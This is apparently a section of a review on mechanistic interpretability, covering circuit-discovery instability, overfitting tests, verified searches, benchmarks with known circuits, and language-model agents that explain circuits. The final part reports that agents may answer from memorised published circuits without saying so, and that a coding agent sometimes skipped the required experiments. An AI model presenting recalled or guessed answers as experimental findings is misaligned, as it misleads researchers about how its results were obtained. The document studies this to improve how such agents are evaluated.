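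Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable in this way. Mahale ran gradient-based searches with 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, including different metrics, ablations and corrupted prompts, and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers, so two people studying the same model could easily report contradictory findings.

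Much of this comes from differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. One circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, as calculated from Mahale's size counts. Those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed in their main layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

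Mahale's other finding, that circuits fail on the same prompts little more often than chance would predict, is harder to dismiss. Two circuits that work in the same way should tend to fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two circuits always agree, and found a value of 0.015. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so their disagreements mean little, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

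Bayat Makou and colleagues report that two of their circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, which is about what chance would produce. In the four larger models, the circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average. Two circuits with 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 79% of prompts, and two with 96% accuracy would agree on 92%. Neither study therefore shows that circuits with similar scores make the same mistakes. Anyone who used one of these circuits to predict where the model will fail could get a different answer from another circuit that scored just as well.

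## Tests for overfitted and spurious components

Circuits with similar scores can make different mistakes, partly because every search fits some chance patterns in its data. A component is spurious if the search kept it because of such a pattern, and not because the model uses it for the task.

### How a search overfits

The most obvious cause of spurious components is a shortage of prompts. An edge's measured effect is its true average effect plus an error that depends on which prompts the researcher used. Suppose 3,000 edges do nothing for the task, and each has a 1% chance of looking useful on a particular set of prompts. A search that tests them all will keep about 30, or 30% of a 100-edge circuit.

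*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that searches the thousands of features inside a language model for those associated with a topic, such as Spanish text. The agent applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard statistical method that limits the expected share of false finds among the features it keeps. It also drops features whose effect is too small to matter. ACDC's threshold and a top-*k* cutoff include no correction for false finds.

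A second cause is choosing the best of several circuits by a score and then reporting that same score. Suppose sixteen candidates all have a true faithfulness of 0.90, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of the sixteen errors will be on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.035, so the selected circuit will score around 0.935. This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 0.050 for 100 and 0.077 for 10,000.

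Candidate circuits usually share prompts and many of their edges, so the errors in their scores are correlated. This reduces the inflation, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect which circuit is selected. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 0.018. Using four times as many prompts would also halve it.

Validation can also miss spurious components if it makes the same assumptions as the search. For example, a search that always replaces ablated activations with values from the same corrupted prompts may keep components that only offset something odd in those values. Scoring the circuit with the same values will reward those components again, even on new clean prompts.

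Different checks catch different failures:

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same templates | Components that help only with particular names or numbers | Dependence on the wording |
| New templates | Dependence on the wording | Anything all the templates share |
| Random circuits of equal size | A circuit no better than chance | Surplus components in a good circuit |
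| Removing each component alone | Components that do nothing | Pairs that cancel each other out |
| A different ablation | Components that suit only one replacement value | Accidents of the clean prompts |
| Repeating the search on resampled data | Components that come and go with the sample | Errors that every run repeats |

A circuit that combines two mechanisms, or that consists of parts every task needs, could pass all six.

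### New prompts and resampled data

Researchers can easily remove selection inflation by setting some prompts aside, choosing a circuit without them, and then scoring only that circuit on them. The circuit's luck on the search prompts doesn't carry over to the held-out prompts, so in the example its expected score falls back to 0.90. This works only once, because using held-out scores to choose between circuits turns the held-out prompts into search data. The circuits that PATCHES evolved scored about as well on unseen equations as in the search, while Khadka apparently set no prompts aside.

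New templates are a stricter test, but a failure is also harder to interpret, because the circuit may have overfitted to the old wording or the model may use different components for the new wording.

Besides testing a finished circuit on held-out prompts, one can test the search itself by repeating it on slightly different data and comparing the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset until the new one is the same size. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all.

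Across 100 such datasets, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means they shared 72% of their edges if they were of equal size. The average was 0.79 for freshly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, or nearly 90% of the edges. Resampling old prompts may change the circuit more than writing new ones because a bootstrap sample has fewer distinct prompts, which makes the edge scores noisier. The averages also cover different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

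To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, and in EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but if the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is still about 22% of the mean with 20 prompts and 4.5% with 500. Any edge whose score is within that margin of the cutoff can move in or out of the circuit.

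Changing the method's settings made an even bigger difference. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from one variant of EAP shared only one edge with the median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.07. However, the seven circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them does the task, it is not surprising that the search did not settle on one. The Jaccard index is also very sensitive for circuits this small. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers it to 0.71, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for a stable circuit.

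Seth and colleagues, by contrast, report that EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP produce highly stable circuits across resampled data. The amount of instability evidently depends on the set-up, which is a reason to measure it for each new circuit.

An unstable result can mean that the data are too noisy, or that several circuits fit the behaviour equally well. Repeating the search with more prompts would help tell these apart, because it should reduce only the instability caused by noise. A stable result can still be wrong. For example, EAP scores an edge in a flat region of the model as 0 however often one resamples the prompts, even if the edge matters.

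### Random circuits and surplus edges

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned several of these checks into formal statistical tests and applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had used as ground truth for evaluating automated searches. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four were the hand-built circuits for IOI, greater-than, docstring and induction.

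The random circuits used for the comparison with chance consisted of complete paths between input and output, so that information could get through. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This test is easier to pass than it seems, because a random circuit can fail just because it lacks one essential edge. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each with probability 0.9, it has all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Beating random circuits is therefore good evidence that a circuit contains the essential edges, but hardly any evidence that its other edges belong there.

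Shi and colleagues removed edges in order of importance, starting with the least important, and could discard about 20% of the IOI circuit and 50% of the greater-than circuit with little change in faithfulness.

To test a single edge, they first estimated how much removing an edge that does nothing changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured the average absolute change in the task score. Repeating this up to 10,000 times produced a reference distribution. They called a circuit edge unnecessary if there was significant evidence that removing it did not have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. Because a circuit has many edges to test, they used the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

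A circuit passes this minimality test if it has no edges that are unnecessary in this sense. There were two other strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit has to outperform the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model have to be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.

| Test | Two compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
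|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed everything.

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt will therefore fail, while one with large errors will pass if it scores too high on half the prompts and too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that there was no significant evidence of a problem, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

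Removing components one at a time can also miss spurious components. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network that receives two bits, *x* and *y*, and should output *y*. One of its circuits has three components, of which the first outputs *y* and the other two both output *x*. The network combines all three with XOR, so the two copies of *x* cancel. Removing only one copy leaves the other uncancelled and gives wrong answers. Removing the first component leaves a constant output of 0, which is wrong when *y* is 1. Each component therefore looks essential, but removing both copies of *x* together leaves a single component that always gives the right answer.

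A name mover and a negative name mover of similar strength could cancel in much the same way. Testing every pair would catch this, but a 400-edge circuit would need 79,800 measurements instead of 400, and larger groups can cancel too.

The criteria that Wang and colleagues used for IOI (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) don't solve this problem. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet all three and still contain a smaller circuit that also meets them. Removing components can even make an incomplete circuit complete.

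### Changing the ablation

Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits in small image classifiers still match the full model when the ablation changes. They searched for circuits with either zero or mean ablation, then checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full model for every activation that the ablated parts could produce on a continuous range of inputs. Across four sets of images, 38% to 58% of the zero-ablation circuits passed, as did 33% to 63% of the mean-ablation circuits. The test is demanding because a circuit fails if even one combination of activations moves it too far from the full model, however rarely that combination would occur.

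A circuit can fail under a different type of ablation even if the search didn't overfit, because zero and resample ablation can require different circuits. A cleaner check for overfitting is to keep the same type of ablation and draw new corrupted prompts.

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop after removing a circuit, and so a high necessity score, may therefore be partly an effect of the replacement values.

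### Searches with proofs

A search can also check robustness as it runs. Hadad and colleagues remove components one at a time, much as ACDC does, but they accept a removal only if they can prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a small region around each sample image. To prove this, they join the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input, then run α,β-CROWN, a verification program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs.

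Every circuit found in this way was robust, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from a search that tested only sample inputs. The proven circuits were slightly larger, with an average of 19 components instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit instead of less than a second. These networks are very small, and today's verification programs can't handle large language models. The proof also covers only small changes to the sample images, so a circuit could still fail on a new photograph.

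Proofs can also establish how small a faithful circuit can be. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components such that every faithful circuit includes at least one of them. In the earlier example, component D needs a total input of 2 and receives 2 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C. D receives only 1 if A and B are both removed, or if A and C are, so both pairs are blocking sets. The smallest group with a member in each pair is A alone, which is the circuit ACDC misses when it tests A first.

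This reasoning requires that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Negative components can break that rule under ordinary scoring, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds for their robustness checks if the range of replacement values is wide enough. When the rule holds, removing components one at a time leaves no surplus groups like the two copies of *x*, although it may still miss the smallest circuit.

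The experiments used blocking sets of up to three components. GPT-2 small's edges form about 5.7 trillion sets of three, so the method would need a much coarser graph or a short list of candidates for that model.

Other circuit discovery methods face the same difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of circuit discovery in multilayer perceptrons are NP-hard, including finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the model's output on a single input. No algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even approximate solutions are hard to find for many of these versions.

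A less ambitious but achievable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. A program can put the components in any order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more makes the circuit fail. This takes very few tests, but the resulting circuit may be far larger than necessary.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and trained models may have regularities that make good circuits easier to find. A learned policy would have to exploit these regularities, and it still couldn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network without sometimes taking impractically long.

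### Models whose circuit is known in advance

All of these tests compare a circuit with the model's behaviour. Researchers can check directly whether a search found the right components only in a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, produces such models by converting programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

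Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a search could succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to real models. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the IOI circuit. Each was trained to imitate a reference model with a known circuit. The training procedure swapped activations between runs of the reference model, made the corresponding swaps in the new model, and adjusted the new model until both responded alike. It also penalised any influence from components outside the intended circuit.

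They found that search methods behaved similarly on these models and on naturally trained ones. But the penalty that makes the correct answer clear also discourages backup components and stray interactions, which cause many of the problems in real models.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, took their known circuit from theory. They studied a graph neural network, which stores a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the node's neighbours. They trained it to compute shortest distances from a starting node, as on a road map. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating one update for every node *v*:

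*d*(*v*) ← min over neighbours *u* of ( *d*(*u*) + length of the road from *u* to *v* ).

Earlier theoretical work predicted that a network trained with a penalty on its weights would implement two rounds of this algorithm with just ten parameters. MINAR scores every connection between neurons, using EAP, EAP-IG or simpler measures. For each high-scoring connection, it adds the highest-scoring complete path from input to output through that connection, so the circuit has no dead ends.

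Every scoring method but one recovered the ten predicted parameters among 18,240 edges. The circuit alone had an error of 0.0545 on new graphs, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it raised the error to about 21,871.

However, the ten parameters were not hard to find. One of the successful methods ranked connections by the size of their weights, which works when the training penalty has pushed nearly all the other weights towards zero. The network performed well on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit was still much larger at that point. The final ten parameters did not work on their own until about pass 3,000.

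WeightGrad, the one method that failed, scores each connection by the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight. He et al. then tried the same methods on a denser network with 99,712 edges, trained on seven graph problems. Nobody knows the correct circuits for these problems, so they scored the circuits on sufficiency and necessity combined. WeightGrad often beat EAP and EAP-IG, while ranking by weight size did worst on most of the problems. A method's success on the known circuit was therefore a poor predictor of its success even on another graph neural network.

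Trained language models differ greatly from test cases with known circuits. They use the same components for many tasks, and no training penalty reduces each task to a handful of weights. These test cases are still useful for finding bugs and for counting false positives, which can't be counted when the true circuit is unknown. Even if a search does well on known circuits, the circuits it finds in a language model need the same checks as any others.

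### When the searcher has read the literature

For language models, researchers often judge a search by whether it recovers published circuits. Agreement is some evidence that the search works, but the IOI and greater-than circuits contain many surplus edges, so a better search should disagree with them in places. Published descriptions of individual components can also be doubtful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head, and found that on 150 ordinary text samples it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

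Agreement is even weaker evidence when a language-model agent finds or explains the circuit. Such agents can design patching experiments, run them and revise their hypotheses, so they could take part in the search as well as explain its results. But they may also have memorised published circuits, as GPT-5 had with IOI. The agent in this study, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a finished circuit and had to work out what each part does. Claude could also list the IOI heads and their roles without any experiments. Yet during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the published terms, so its reports gave little sign that it might have relied on memory.

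Asking a model to recall the published circuit is a sensible first check, but it is not enough. In a task that required tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not recall the published circuit but could still guess a similar algorithm.

The researchers tested whether the agent, Claude, used its evidence by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy on IOI changed little until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then dropped substantially. An agent working purely from memory would not have got worse, so Claude did use the experimental results. Below 70%, it may have relied on memory, or it may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

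They also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping each pair of heads, then calculated how much closer heads were to others in their own group than to heads in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The check evaluates only the grouping, so it wouldn't detect a wrong description of a group or heads missing from the circuit the agent received.

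In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of recall by using 84 models from *InterpBench* and leaving out IOI. The agents again had to explain circuits they were given. For each of 163 components, an agent inspected the activations, proposed a role and tested it with an intervention. At the end, it assigned each component to one of five categories and described the overall task. The researchers also tried three of the four language models on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

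| Model behind the agent | Correct categories | Correct task descriptions | Llama-3-8B components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | not tested |

Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time, which makes the category scores less impressive. The circuits also average only two components. Skipping the interventions lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

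Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their own agent. It described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as their agent did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Grading only the final answers would not have revealed this, so evaluating such an agent also requires checking its experiments.

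Gemini's results show that success on artificial models can carry over poorly to Llama. It gave the best task descriptions on the benchmark but explained only one of the ten Llama components correctly, although a single circuit is a small sample. It often described signals that only correlated with the answer as causes of it. A well-designed ablation would have exposed this error.
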